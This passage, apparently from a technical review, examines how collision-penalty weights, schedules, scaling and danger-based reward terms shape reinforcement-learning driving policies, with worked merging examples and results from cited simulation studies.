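What happens after a collision also affects whether an agent freezes. Cornelisse and colleagues trained driving agents in GPUDrive, a simulator that uses traffic scenes recorded on real roads. One policy controlled up to 64 cars in each scene, and each car had about nine seconds to reach its goal. A car gained 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for hitting another car or the edge of the road.

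Cars could continue after a collision and collect several penalties in one episode. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that a beginner, which drives more or less at random, receives these penalties far more often than it reaches the goal. Its value estimates can become too pessimistic, so training makes actions such as accelerating less likely, and the car learns to stay on the road by not moving. While the car drives this badly, standing still does score higher than accelerating, just as waiting does for the beginner on the ramp.

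Researchers who compared three ways to handle a collision recommend making sure that agents also receive enough positive rewards early on. A large enough bonus for random behaviour can help, because a car that keeps trying different actions will sometimes reach its goal.

| After a collision | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it: the car drives on and pays a penalty | The car experiences many different situations | Estimates may become too pessimistic, and many of the situations are useless for learning |
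| Stop the car where it crashed | Closest to a real crash | Other cars have to learn to drive around it |
| Remove the car, with no penalty | Simple, and there are no penalties to cause pessimism | The car may rarely reach later parts of the route, and frequent restarts slow the simulator |

This comparison is practical advice and isn't backed by side-by-side measurements of the three options. The indifference point shows a weakness in removing a crashed car. A crash and a failure to move both return 0, so when the car has no safe way to reach its goal, any chance of success is worth risking a crash.

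Cornelisse and colleagues let cars keep driving after a collision, and the cars didn't learn to stay still. In 10,000 test scenes that the cars hadn't trained on, they reached 99.8% of their goals and 0.44% of them collided. But the penalty was mild enough that a car that hit something once and still reached its goal got a return of 0.25, more than a car that stayed put. The cars also crashed about once every 30 minutes of driving, so they learned the task well but weren't safe by human standards.

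In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) combine two of the options. They draw the weight of a vehicle collision at random between 0 and 1 and end the drive after a crash only if the weight is at least 0.5. Cars with a lower weight therefore keep gaining experience after a collision, while the rest lose all further reward.

### Starting from a competent policy

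Raising the penalty alone sometimes works, but not reliably. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports raising the collision penalty in an obstacle-avoidance task from 0.2 to 10. The collision rate fell from 6.5% to 1.0%, but only three of the ten training runs kept an average distance of more than 20 millimetres from the obstacle.

Knox and colleagues anticipated the objection that a realistic collision penalty would trap the car in a "conservative local optimum of not moving". One solution they suggest is starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well. In the merging example with K = 1,000, a car that crashes in 1% of its first attempts has an expected return of −1.1 from merging, compared with −10 from waiting. Training therefore favours merging, which gives the car more practice.

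Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took this approach to a double merge, where vehicles on each side of the road need to cross to the other. They first trained the policy to imitate human drivers, then improved it through ten rounds of practice against copies of itself. They describe the result as a demonstration, because it relied on proprietary software and data, and they didn't compare it with training from scratch. Small errors in imitation can also accumulate over a drive.

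Li and Shi gave their agents a few scripted demonstrations of following the rules, along with a reward for each rule followed. Without these additions, the penalty didn't reliably produce agents that both completed the task and obeyed the rules. Li and Shi removed both additions at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much the demonstrations contributed.

### Raising the penalty gradually

Knox and colleagues' other solution is to start with a small collision weight and raise it to its true value as the car improves. They regard the lighter penalty as temporary reward shaping. Once the weight reaches its true value, the reward function again ranks policies as the designer intended. They do not test this schedule.

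In the merging example, attempting a merge scores higher than waiting as long as K is below 19/p − 9.5, where p is the car's current crash rate. This limit determines how quickly the weight could rise.

| Crash rate when the car attempts a merge | Largest K for which trying is better than waiting |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11.6 |
| 50% | 28.5 |
| 10% | 180.5 |
| 1% | 1,890.5 |

The weight would therefore have to follow the car's measured crash rate, since a schedule based only on training time could raise it before a slow learner has learned to avoid crashes. The weight also shouldn't start too low, because with K below 10 the car could learn to crash on purpose to avoid the time penalties, and would have to unlearn this later. Even a well-chosen schedule doesn't solve the problem of rare crashes, because the full penalty applies when crashes are hardest to sample.

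Recent driving research combines such schedules with other changes during training. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) describes one that increases the penalties for collisions and leaving the road while reducing the reward for progress to zero. Traffic also becomes denser towards the end of training, so better driving wouldn't by itself show that the rising penalty had helped. In *CORAL* (2026), a system for urban driving, the penalty for running a red light begins in the second stage of training and rises gradually. The reward for reaching the destination also grows from stage to stage, which reduces the relative weight of any penalty that doesn't grow with it.

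In route planning, *LMask* (2025) directly compares fixed penalties for breaking a route's constraints with a penalty that rises from 0.5 to at most 2.

| Penalty | Solutions that broke a constraint | Excess over the reference solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.10% | 3.97% |
| 1 | 0.19% | 2.52% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 2.78% |
| Rising from 0.5 to at most 2 | 0.18% | 2.48% |

The schedule did only slightly better than a fixed penalty of 1. The largest fixed penalty led to the fewest violations but worse routes, and the smallest made training unstable. The largest penalty was also only four times the smallest, whereas a car on the ramp might need a hundredfold increase.

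Schedules that raise the penalty during training can fail because algorithms often reduce the learning rate, the size of each update, as training progresses. According to *A Computational Method for Solving the Stochastic Joint Replenishment Problem* (2025), a study of inventory control, a low initial penalty can let violations become established. By the time the penalty rises, the updates may be too small to correct them. The study's schedule therefore raises the penalty early and delays most of the learning rate reduction until the penalty is near its final value.

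Li and Shi use the reverse order, applying the penalty from the start and phasing it out once the agent follows the rules. This removes guidance that the agent no longer needs. But if breaking a rule makes the task easier and training continues without the penalty, the agent has an incentive to start breaking it again. For a collision penalty, the final reward function would also no longer be the one the designer wanted.

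### Scaling and clipping rewards

Dividing every reward by the same number makes large penalties smaller without changing the ranking of policies, and can make the return easier for a neural network to predict. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) finds that such scaling helped when the network predicting returns had only 1 or 10 training steps per round, but made no significant difference with 100. Scaling therefore seems to help mainly when that network is undertrained.

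Scaling down the rewards doesn't help when crashes are rare. If the designer divides all the rewards in the merging example by 32, the standard deviation of the quick merge's reward falls to 1, but its one-point advantage falls to 0.03. The car still needs 100,000 episodes to estimate that advantage with the same relative precision.

Clipping replaces any reward outside a chosen range with the nearest value inside it. Unlike scaling, this changes the ratios between rewards. If the algorithm clips each reward in the merging example to between −1 and 1, a quick merge that succeeds after ten seconds returns 0.1, a patient merge returns −0.9 and a crash after five seconds returns −1.4. Before clipping, with K = 1,000, the best policy rejected any quick merge with a crash risk above 0.099%. After clipping, it accepts a risk of up to 67%, whatever the original penalty was.

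Clipping can still be useful when the extreme rewards aren't the ones that matter. In *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026) trained simulated robots to reach and hold a target position, with a penalty for speed. Large speed penalties generally made the robots less successful, and Zhang and colleagues think this helps explain why clipping works in practice. The robots could learn the tasks without a speed penalty, so limiting it removed nothing they needed. Very large penalties also spoiled the results when the researchers calculated movements directly, without reinforcement learning, so some of the failures may have come from the objective rather than the learning process.

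Normalising rewards separately for each episode can also remove the designer's penalty. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) does this for a power grid, where line failures cause penalties far larger than ordinary costs. During training, it subtracts the episode's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the episode's standard deviation. The same training settings then worked on two grids of different sizes.

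On the ramp, however, the method would make a crash in the fifth second count as about −2, whether K was 5 or 1,000. It would also make the rewards in every episode sum to zero, so without discounting, a crash and a successful merge would have the same total reward.

Che and colleagues found a related effect in a common method of training language models that normalises rewards within a group of attempts at the same question. If only one attempt in the group gives an answer, its normalised reward depends on whether the answer is right but not on the size of the penalty. With a penalty of λ = 4.5, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 82%. Once answers become rare, this method instead encourages the model to answer whenever that chance is above 50%.

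## The trade-off between task success and collisions as the weight changes

A designer who doesn't know which collision penalty to use can try several and compare the driving that results. In this weight sweep, the designer solves for or trains one driving policy for each value of K, then tests all the policies in the same traffic. Each policy gives one point on a graph of collision rate against some measure of task performance.

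The axes should show outcomes, such as collisions per trip, rather than the return. Changing K changes the return of every episode with a crash, so returns under K = 20 and K = 1,000 are on different scales.

There is no reason to choose a car that crashes more often than another and also does the task worse. A car is on the Pareto frontier if no other car is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Along the frontier, any improvement in task performance comes with more collisions. The designer still has to choose a point on the frontier, but can see how much task performance they would give up for a lower collision rate.

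### Policies that no penalty selects

Suppose the merging car can choose from only three policies. The task return in the table is the expected return without the collision penalty, which equals 10 × P(merge) − 0.1 × (average duration).

| Policy | Merges | Average duration | Crashes | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 100% | 50 s | 0% | 5 |
| Middling | 98% | 38 s | 2% | 6 |
| Bold | 96% | 6 s | 4% | 9 |

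All three are on the Pareto frontier, because each row of the table has a higher task return and more crashes than the row above it. Subtracting K × P(crash) from the task return gives the expected return under a penalty of K.

| Policy | K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Middling | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Bold | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The best policy switches from bold to patient at K = 100, and the crash rate drops from 4% to zero. Raising K from 95 to 105 therefore changes the car's behaviour, even though the much larger increase from 10 to 90 does not.

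The middling policy is never the best, because it beats the patient policy only if K is below 50 and the bold policy only if K is above 150. This is easiest to see on the graph, with crash probability on the horizontal axis and task return on the vertical one. For a given K, policies with the same expected return lie on a straight line with slope K, and the best policy lies on the highest such line. The line from the patient policy to the bold one passes through a task return of 7 at a crash rate of 2%. The middling policy is below that line, so for any K, one of the other two does better. If the middling policy took 18 seconds on average, its task return would be 8, which is above the line, and it would be the best choice for any K between 50 and 150.

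If a coin toss before each trip decided whether the car drove patiently or boldly, the car would also crash in 2% of its trips, with a task return of 7. On average, the designer therefore loses nothing by never getting the middling policy, as long as it is acceptable for the car to drive boldly on half its trips. But a fixed penalty can't reliably produce this mixture, for the reason given earlier. A designer who wants a crash rate of exactly 2% has to specify it directly, using the limits on harm described in a later section.

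Measuring the curve takes many test trips. With 100 trips per car, the bold policy would crash about four times and the middling one about twice. That difference of two percentage points is smaller than its standard error of 2.4 points. With 2,000 trips each, the standard error falls to about half a point. Choosing the best points from a noisy graph favours cars that did well by chance, so the designer should test those cars again on new trips.

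### A small sweep for a highway merge

*Learning Reward Functions for Optimal Highway Merging*, a 2018 Stanford course report by Weiss, illustrates the procedure on a highway merge. It divides the ramp and the adjacent lane into 50 cells each. On each turn, the car either moves forward one, two or three cells or merges, while a single vehicle in the main lane moves at random. The problem is small enough for a computer to calculate the best policy for each set of weights, so learning errors don't affect the results.

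The first reward function rewards the car for merging and subtracts 1 for each turn it spends on the ramp. It also subtracts a closeness weight divided by the sum of the gap to the other vehicle and 0.1, which avoids dividing by zero. Weiss varied the merging reward from 30 to 70 and the closeness weight from 10 to 100. He ran 100 simulations of each policy and recorded how far the car travelled before merging and the inverse of the gap when it merged. The inverse gap stands in for danger because the simulation didn't count collisions.

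Many pairs of weights gave almost the same result, so the points formed clusters. Weiss attributes this to the reward's separate rules for merging and for staying on the ramp. Measuring the gap in whole cells has a similar effect. If the reward for merging is 48, the gap grows by one cell per turn, and the discount factor is 0.9, as in the report, the best policy is as follows.

| Closeness weight | Gap at which the car merges |
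|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | 1 cell |
| 12 to 31 | 2 cells |
| 31 to 56 | 3 cells |
| 56 to 86 | 4 cells |
| 86 to 100 | 5 cells |

A tenfold range of weights produces just five behaviours, with a jump between each and the next.

The second reward function multiplies the car's lane, the positions of the two vehicles and the number of the chosen action by four coefficients, and adds up the results. Its points were more evenly spread and better on both measures. In the examples that Weiss picks out for slow traffic, the first function's car merged after 11 cells with an average inverse gap of 0.42, while the second's merged after 8.2 cells with an inverse gap of 0.14.

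Weiss found this surprising, because the first function contains more knowledge about merging. But in the second example, the reward rises by 0.17 for every cell by which the other vehicle is ahead, which rewards letting it pass. The first function scores a gap in front the same as a gap behind, and it penalises time although the graph measures distance. The second may have done better because it was closer to what Weiss plotted.

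The other vehicle also moved more slowly in the traffic used to calculate the policies, averaging between 1.2 and 1.7 cells per turn, than in the test, where it averaged 2. The curves therefore show the best trade-offs only among the policies he tried, and better policies for the test traffic may exist.

### When more weight on safety lowers success

In oversteer, a car's rear tyres lose grip and it turns more sharply than the driver intended. Lee and Kong (2025), in *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, trained a simulated car to recover from oversteer without hitting anything. The car enters a slippery three-lane road at 70 km/h, receives a sideways kick to its rear wheels, and meets up to two obstacles 30 to 70 metres ahead. The car learned by trial and error and from 200 recorded attempts by a human driver.

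The car gains 50 points for regaining control and loses 50 for spinning, leaving the road or hitting an obstacle. At each step it also receives three weighted terms:

- a safety term for its distance from the nearest obstacle or road edge, with a weight of 0.8
- a progress term for moving forward, with a weight of 0.2
- an auxiliary term for staying near its original lane and limiting acceleration, sideways slip and fast steering, with a weight of 0.2

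With these weights, the car succeeded in 81.8% of 500 test episodes. Lee and Kong then changed one weight at a time, trained the car again, and tested each version in 100 episodes.

| Weight changed | Success with the lower weight | Success with the higher weight |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (0.4 or 1.2) | 78% | 65% |
| Progress (0.1 or 0.3) | 59% | 73% |
| Auxiliary (0.1 or 0.3) | 38% | 66% |

Raising the safety weight reduced success, and so did lowering the progress weight. Lee and Kong suggest that too much weight on safety made the car overly cautious while it was recovering, and that too little reward for progress gave it too little incentive to complete the manoeuvre. Halving the auxiliary weight reduced success the most. The auxiliary term is partly about comfort, but some of the behaviour it encourages is also needed to keep the car from spinning.

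The safety weight in this experiment multiplies a distance term that counts the edge of the road as an obstacle. The collision penalty is separate and stayed at 50 throughout. On a straight road with lanes 3.5 metres wide, the distance term is about 0.28 per step for a car in the middle lane and −0.42 for one in an outer lane. Over 100 steps (five seconds), a car in an outer lane therefore gets about 56 points less than one in the middle lane with a weight of 0.8, and about 85 less with a weight of 1.2. Both differences are larger than the collision penalty. The higher weight may therefore have discouraged the car from using an outer lane even when the obstacles left no other way through.

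The original weights also left little room for improvement. Lee and Kong judged that 87 of the original car's 91 failures were unavoidable, because obstacles blocked the whole path it was skidding along. No policy could have succeeded in more than about 83% of all the episodes, so changing the weights could lower the success rate much more than it could raise it.

The drop to 78% is small enough to be chance, since a success rate measured over 100 episodes has a standard error of about four points. The other drops are too large to be explained this way, but Lee and Kong don't report how many times they trained each version, and two training runs with identical weights can also produce cars that drive differently. The success rate also doesn't separate collisions from spins, so a safety weight of 1.2 might have reduced collisions while causing more spins. These results therefore don't form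 a trade-off curve between success and collisions.

### Penalties of 1 and 1,000

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained soft actor-critic, the algorithm that rewards random behaviour, with a penalty of either 1 or 1,000 for every step that ended outside a safe region. They trained each version ten times from different random starting points, or seeds, and tested every resulting policy in 1,000 episodes.

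In both tasks, following the reference movement exactly would break a safety limit. In the first, a simulated vehicle follows a weaving path for 20 seconds and has to stay within 1.8 metres of the lane's centre, but the path swings out to 2.5 metres. In the second, a four-rotor drone has to stay below a ceiling at 3 metres, but the vertical loop it is meant to follow reaches 3.5 metres. The task reward depends only on how closely the vehicle or drone follows its reference movement and how much control effort it uses.

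| Task | Penalty per step | Episodes with no violation | Typical position error | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 8.12 m |
| Lane keeping | 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | none |
| Drone loop | 1 | 47.3% | 1.00 m | 0.62 m |
| Drone loop | 1,000 | 99.9% | 1.14 m | 0.004 m |

In the lane-keeping task, the larger penalty eliminated violations and roughly doubled the average sideways error. In the drone task, the safer policy also had a larger average position error, but the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

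The reward function explains why a penalty of 1 did so little to keep the vehicle in its lane. At the widest point of the path, a vehicle that stops at the lane's edge is 0.7 metres from where it should be, which lowers its reward by about 7.6 points per step. It can avoid that reduction by leaving the lane and taking a penalty of only 1. A penalty of 1,000 is more than a hundred times the largest reduction it could avoid. The critical value is probably around 8, though speed and heading also affect the reward. The experiment tested only two penalties, one far below this value and one far above it, so it doesn't show whether violations fall gradually or all at once.

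A penalty of 1 is relatively heavier for the drone than for the vehicle. If the drone stays at the ceiling at the top of the loop, it loses only 0.5 points per step for its height error. This could explain why nearly half its episodes were safe, compared with 1.8% for the vehicle. The drone may still cross the ceiling because matching the loop's speed and rotation earns further points. Results also differed greatly between seeds. With the small penalty, the 95% confidence interval for the drone's typical safety rate runs from 7% to 90%, so a single training run could have made the penalty look either effective or ineffective.

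Neither lane-keeping policy was on the Pareto frontier. If the vehicle followed the path up to the lane's edge and stayed there until the path came back, its error would be about 0.35 metres, without any violation. Yun and colleagues' method, which blocks unsafe actions, had an error of 0.53 metres, matching the accuracy of the low-penalty policy, and no violations in the tests. The extra error under a penalty of 1,000 therefore came mostly from failing to find the best safe policy, and only partly from having to stay in the lane. Any weight sweep that relies on learning has this problem, because its results depend on both what the task allows and how well the algorithm learned.

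### Choosing the penalty after training

A full sweep requires a separate training run for each weight, but conditioning the neural network on the weight requires only one run. At the start of each episode, the training program draws K at random and uses it to calculate the rewards. It also gives K to the network as an extra input, alongside the positions and speeds of the vehicles. After training, the designer sets this input to the desired weight, and the network should drive as if it had been trained with only that weight.

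Suppose the merging car can either take a gap with a 2% crash risk or wait to make a patient merge. It should take the gap if K is below 40.5 and wait if K is higher. A network that takes K as an input can learn both responses. Without that input, it can do no better than the optimal policy for the average K, because any policy's expected return is linear in K.

Conditioning doesn't remove the limits of weighted sums. For each value of K, training still favours the policy with the highest weighted sum, so it won't favour the middling policy in the earlier table. The network also has to learn a range of behaviours, and it may not drive sensibly with a K outside the range used in training.

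Recent driving research combines conditioning with self-play, in which copies of one network control all the cars on the road. Random weights then also fill the traffic with both cautious and reckless drivers. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (June 2026), Rowe, Girgis and colleagues used a weighted sum of terms for collisions, leaving the road, comfort and other aims. Each car received its own random weights at the start of every episode. They then trained a second network, which drives from camera images, to copy the first one under the same weights.

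Rowe and colleagues tested the camera-based self-play network in realistic reconstructions of real streets, against a network of the same design that had learned by imitating human drivers. The self-play network had a slightly higher average driving score, 38.5 out of 100 compared with 35.7. But it scored lower in the most difficult scenes, where other cars try to cause collisions, 21.6 compared with 32.5. The researchers found that the imitation network tended to outrun the hostile cars by driving fast, while the self-play network gave way to them and often got stuck. Across all the tests, the imitation network's collisions happened at an average of 5.27 metres per second, and the self-play network's at 1.95.

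This is the same conflict as on the ramp, where a careful car can fail because it never finds a safe moment to go. But the two networks learned in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty weight.

### What the setting changed in self-play traffic

Sisask et al. measured that effect more directly. Their August 2026 study trains cars on a map of Tartu, in Estonia, with the penalty

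collision penalty = C × (1 + 0.1 × speed in metres per second)

The network receives each car's C, a random number between 0 and 1, as input. A separate coefficient with the same range and formula applies to hitting the edge of the road. Reaching a waypoint on the route always earns 0.25 points, and a route has at most eight waypoints. At 10 metres per second, the collision penalty for a car with C = 1 equals the reward for all eight waypoints, while the penalty for a car with C = 0.1 is less than the reward for one.

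A collision ends the drive only if C is at least 0.5, so the effect of raising C jumps at that value. At 10 metres per second, a car that crashes with C = 0.49 loses 0.98 points and continues, while one with C = 0.5 loses 1 point and all its remaining waypoints, worth up to another 2. Raising C by 0.01 can therefore triple the points lost in a crash.

Sisask et al. counted collisions during the last tenth of one training run. Pairs in which both cars had C below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs and 8% of collisions, and 49% of collisions involved a car with C below 0.1. If the 49% includes the 8%, then 41% of collisions involved exactly one such car and 51% involved none.

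| Cars in the pair with C below 0.1 | Share of pairs | Share of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1% | 8% |
| One | 18% | 41% |
| Neither | 81% | 51% |

A pair of reckless cars was about 13 times as likely to collide as a pair with no reckless car, so the network had learned to drive differently for different values of C. When one car in a pair had a low value, however, the other car's value made little difference. Sisask et al. suggest that avoiding a collision takes cooperation, which limits what one careful driver can do.

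Cars with a low coefficient hit the edge of the road more often, but above about 0.25 the coefficient made no further difference. Sisask et al. think that a car has little to gain from hitting the edge, so even a small penalty is enough to discourage it. The remaining incidents would then be mistakes, which a larger penalty on the same scale doesn't prevent.

Sisask et al. tested their networks in the CARLA driving simulator with the penalty coefficients set to the highest values used in training. Over three sets of routes, the better network had 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, broadly similar to Gigaflow, the earlier self-play system they were trying to reproduce. But on the standard test routes its overall driving score was only 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. It often ignored stop signs, for which it had no reward, and left its planned route. It also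 got stuck, for example when it tried to pass a vehicle while another was approaching, and both it and the approaching vehicle braked and neither gave way.

The network also ran red lights, although the penalty for this was at its maximum. In training, the penalty applied when a car crossed a line painted across its own lane, so the car could avoid it by entering the junction through the oncoming lane. The car did this in about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask et al. watched. Most of the others happened because CARLA defines a violation differently from the training penalty. A higher weight would only strengthen the incentive to drive around the line. Sisask et al. propose an additional penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red.

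### Comparing weights and traffic

The penalties in these experiments aren't on a common scale, so researchers can't take the best weight from one study and use it in another. Lee and Kong's 50-point penalty equals the reward for one successful recovery. A penalty of 1 is enough to cancel half a route's waypoint rewards in Tartu, but too small to keep Yun and colleagues' vehicle in its lane. Researchers could make their results easier to compare by reporting what the agent gains from taking a risk in each task, so that readers can calculate the indifference point.

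The shape of a curve also depends on the simulated traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested this with cars that had trained in self-play for up to 100 billion steps. Some used a simple reward for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, while others had extra terms for comfort and keeping to the lane. Both kinds had low rates of at-fault collisions among cars like themselves, but this did not carry over to traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car ahead. Neither long training nor the more detailed reward solved the problem. The study describes Gigaflow's random weights as an effective remedy because they expose the network to more kinds of driver.

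Testing a range of penalty weights in only one kind of traffic can therefore make a penalty look sufficient when the car has only learned how those particular drivers behave. On a real ramp, the drivers in the main lane haven't trained with the car and may not brake when it expects them to. Repeating the tests with several kinds of simulated driver would show how much the success and collision rates at each weight change, though none of those drivers may behave like the people on a particular road.

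## Penalising danger and severity as well as the crash

A collision penalty changes the return only when a collision happens. If two cars both take ten seconds to merge, the one that pulls in half a second ahead of a lorry gets the same 9 points as the one that pulls in three seconds ahead. A car that crashes loses K whether it scrapes another car's mirror or drives into a stationary queue. Abouelazm and colleagues object to both features in their 2024 review and recommend a crash penalty that depends on severity and on whom the car hits, together with a term that rises continuously with danger.

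### Larger penalties for worse crashes

The energy of an impact grows with the square of the closing speed, the speed at which the two vehicles approach each other. *How to Brake?* (2025), which trains a car to brake in emergencies with one vehicle ahead and another behind, penalises collisions in proportion to this square. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025), the penalty instead rises linearly, from half its maximum at standstill to the full amount at top speed. The table scales both formulas to a maximum of 100 points at 20 metres per second.

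| Speed at impact | Flat penalty | Straight line: 100 × (0.5 + 0.5 × v/20) | Square: 100 × (v/20)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 100 | 55 | 1 |
| 10 m/s | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 20 m/s | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If a car can no longer avoid a crash, braking gains it nothing under a flat penalty, but under the square formula, slowing from 20 to 10 metres per second before impact reduces the penalty by 75 points.

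However, the square formula penalises scrapes very lightly. In the merging example, the highest crash risk worth taking to merge ten seconds sooner is 1 / (9.5 + K), or 0.91% with K = 100. If the crash would happen at 2 metres per second and carry a penalty of only 1 point, that limit rises to 1 / 10.5, or 9.5%. Adding a constant prevents this, as in the LeTS-Drive penalty described earlier, 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), which still deducts about 500 points for a crash when the car is barely moving.

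Abouelazm and colleagues base the penalty on the car's own speed, which works for collisions with stationary obstacles. But on a highway, a car doing 25 metres per second that brushes against one doing 23 would be penalised almost as heavily as if it had hit a wall.

Some designs vary the penalty according to who or what the car hits. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Leaving the road also earns −15, so these one-off rewards give the car no reason to swerve off an otherwise empty road to avoid a pedestrian.

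### Headway and time to collision

Penalties for severity still don't distinguish a near miss from a wide berth. For that, the reward needs a measure of danger that the simulator can calculate at every step. Two common ones are

headway = gap / speed of the vehicle behind

time to collision = gap / closing speed

Abouelazm and colleagues prefer time to collision over headway in their 2024 review. A low time to collision always means someone has to react at once, while a short headway may be harmless. They report that the penalty is usually zero above a threshold and either a constant or 1 / (time to collision) below it. The inverse form penalises a car four times as much at half a second as at two seconds. It has no upper limit, so a near miss could incur a larger penalty than a crash unless the penalty is capped.

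Time to collision can miss a dangerous merge, though. If the car pulls in 10 metres ahead of another vehicle and both are doing 25 metres per second, they aren't getting any closer, so the time to collision is infinite and there is no penalty. But the headway is only 0.4 seconds, and the driver behind couldn't react in time if the car braked. Headway is therefore more useful for judging the size of a gap.

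*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers studies using the CARLA simulator, finds measures of both danger and severity in published rewards. However, the most common components include collision penalties, speed terms and penalties for straying from the lane centre.

Researchers also differ in how they combine the danger term with the rest of the reward. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) subtracts penalties that grow as the gaps to neighbouring vehicles shrink, and replaces the whole reward with a large negative number, such as −3,000, in a crash. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies the reward for progress by several factors, including one for time to collision, none of which falls below 0.1. Danger can remove most of the reward for progress without making it negative, so this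 part of the reward never favours standing still. The paper also applies separate penalties when the time to collision is close to critical.

### A close merge and a wide one

Suppose the merging car spends the last two seconds of each merge in the main lane, and let h be the shorter of the headways in front of it and behind it. The designer adds a penalty for each of those seconds:

headway penalty = w × (1 − h/2) if h is below 2 seconds, and 0 otherwise

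With w = 2, a car that merges with a half-second headway loses 1.5 points per second, or 3 in total. None of the merges in the table ends in a crash.

| Merge | Headway | Return without the headway penalty | Return with w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close, after 10 s | 0.5 s | 9 | 6 |
| Moderate, after 10 s | 1.5 s | 9 | 8 |
| Wide, after 20 s | 2 s or more | 8 | 8 |

The wide merge now scores two points more than the close one, and waiting ten seconds for it is worthwhile unless the early gap offers more than 1.5 seconds of headway. Raising K couldn't have changed this ranking, because neither merge ends in a crash. Even if the close merge had a 0.1% crash risk, K would have to be above about 990 to make the wide merge better. The car would then receive the crash penalty in only about one in a thousand close merges. It receives the headway penalty in every close merge, so the difference is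 much easier to learn from that penalty.

The new weight can also be too large. If the only gaps in heavy traffic have a headway of half a second, a merge has a return of 9 − 1.5w. When w is above about 12.7, that return is lower than the −10 for waiting out the episode, so the car stays on the ramp even if it could merge safely every time.

The designer also has to specify which vehicles count towards the penalty. If traffic passing the car while it waited on the ramp counted, the car could lose up to 200 extra points during a full wait, and K might have to be as high as 210 to deter it from crashing to avoid that loss.

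### Risk fields and the 2025 risk-aware reward

A risk field assigns a penalty to every position around a vehicle or obstacle, highest at its surface and falling with distance. The idea comes from artificial potential fields, which robot designers have long used to steer robots away from obstacles. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds risk fields to a planner that simulates possible futures. The planner's crash penalty is a constant divided by the number of simulated steps before the crash, because a crash simulated further ahead is less likely to happen. A crash ten steps ahead counts for a tenth as much as one on the next step. The fields give an earlier warning.

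In their 2025 study, Abouelazm and colleagues calculate risk in two directions, along the road and across it:

risk = 1 / [(a / r_a)^m + (b / r_b)^n + 1]⁴

Here a and b are the free distances lengthwise and sideways, r_a and r_b are the clearances the designer wants, and m and n are 2 or 4 depending on how the vehicles are moving. The risk is 1 when the vehicles touch and 1/16 when one distance equals the desired clearance and the other is zero. (The formula needs a floor of zero for a and b. As printed, it would assign almost no risk to a car directly behind another, because their widths overlap and b is negative.)

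The car receives two such penalties, each with a weight of 0.5. One uses fixed clearances of 2 metres lengthwise and half a metre sideways. The other calculates them from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for safe distances that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017. For a car following another, the rule assumes that the leader suddenly brakes as hard as it can while the follower accelerates for a short reaction time and then brakes gently:

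clearance = v × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_lead² / (2 × b_max)

The study sets the reaction time ρ to 0.3 seconds, the acceleration a to 6 metres per second squared, and the braking rates b_min and b_max to 4 and 8 metres per second squared. With these settings, the follower needs a gap of 4.7 metres at 4 metres per second. Two cars both travelling at 25 metres per second would need a gap of about 58 metres, a headway of 2.3 seconds, although their time to collision is infinite because their speeds are equal.

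For vehicles on crossing paths, the second penalty uses time to collision instead. It is zero at seven seconds or more, 0.3 at three and a half seconds, and 1 at 0.7 seconds or less. If several vehicles are nearby, only the most dangerous one counts.

Abouelazm and colleagues rank the driving aims in levels and give each level a quarter of the weight of the one above. Progress and risk share a weight of 1, driving style gets 0.25 and comfort 0.0625. They rank progress high because a car rewarded too little for it may learn never to move. The car loses 1 point for each step in which it breaks a traffic rule. When an episode ends in success, a collision or a departure from the road, a one-off reward or penalty of up to 50 points replaces all of these. They don't penalise running out of time, so as not to discourage the car from waiting. Because the levels are combined in a weighted sum, enough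 progress can still outweigh danger.

The crash penalty alone would tolerate a great deal of risk. Leaving out the per-step terms, success earns 50, a full-speed crash costs 50 and waiting until time runs out earns 0, so the indifference point is 50%. (The average returns in the study are all between −2 and 1, so Abouelazm and colleagues presumably rescaled the rewards, which wouldn't change this ratio if they scaled all of them equally.)

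The cars learned to cross junctions without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator, and were tested at three junctions that weren't used in training. The two baselines use reduced versions of the same reward. One covers only traffic rules and progress, and the other adds driving style and comfort. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

| Traffic density | Reward | Success | Collision | Off the road | Average share of route completed |
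|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rules and progress | 34.2% | 42.5% | 23.2% | 57% |
| 0.5 | With style and comfort | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% | 72% |
| 0.5 | With risk as well | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% | 79% |
| 0.75 | Rules and progress | 26.6% | 55.6% | 17.7% | 49% |
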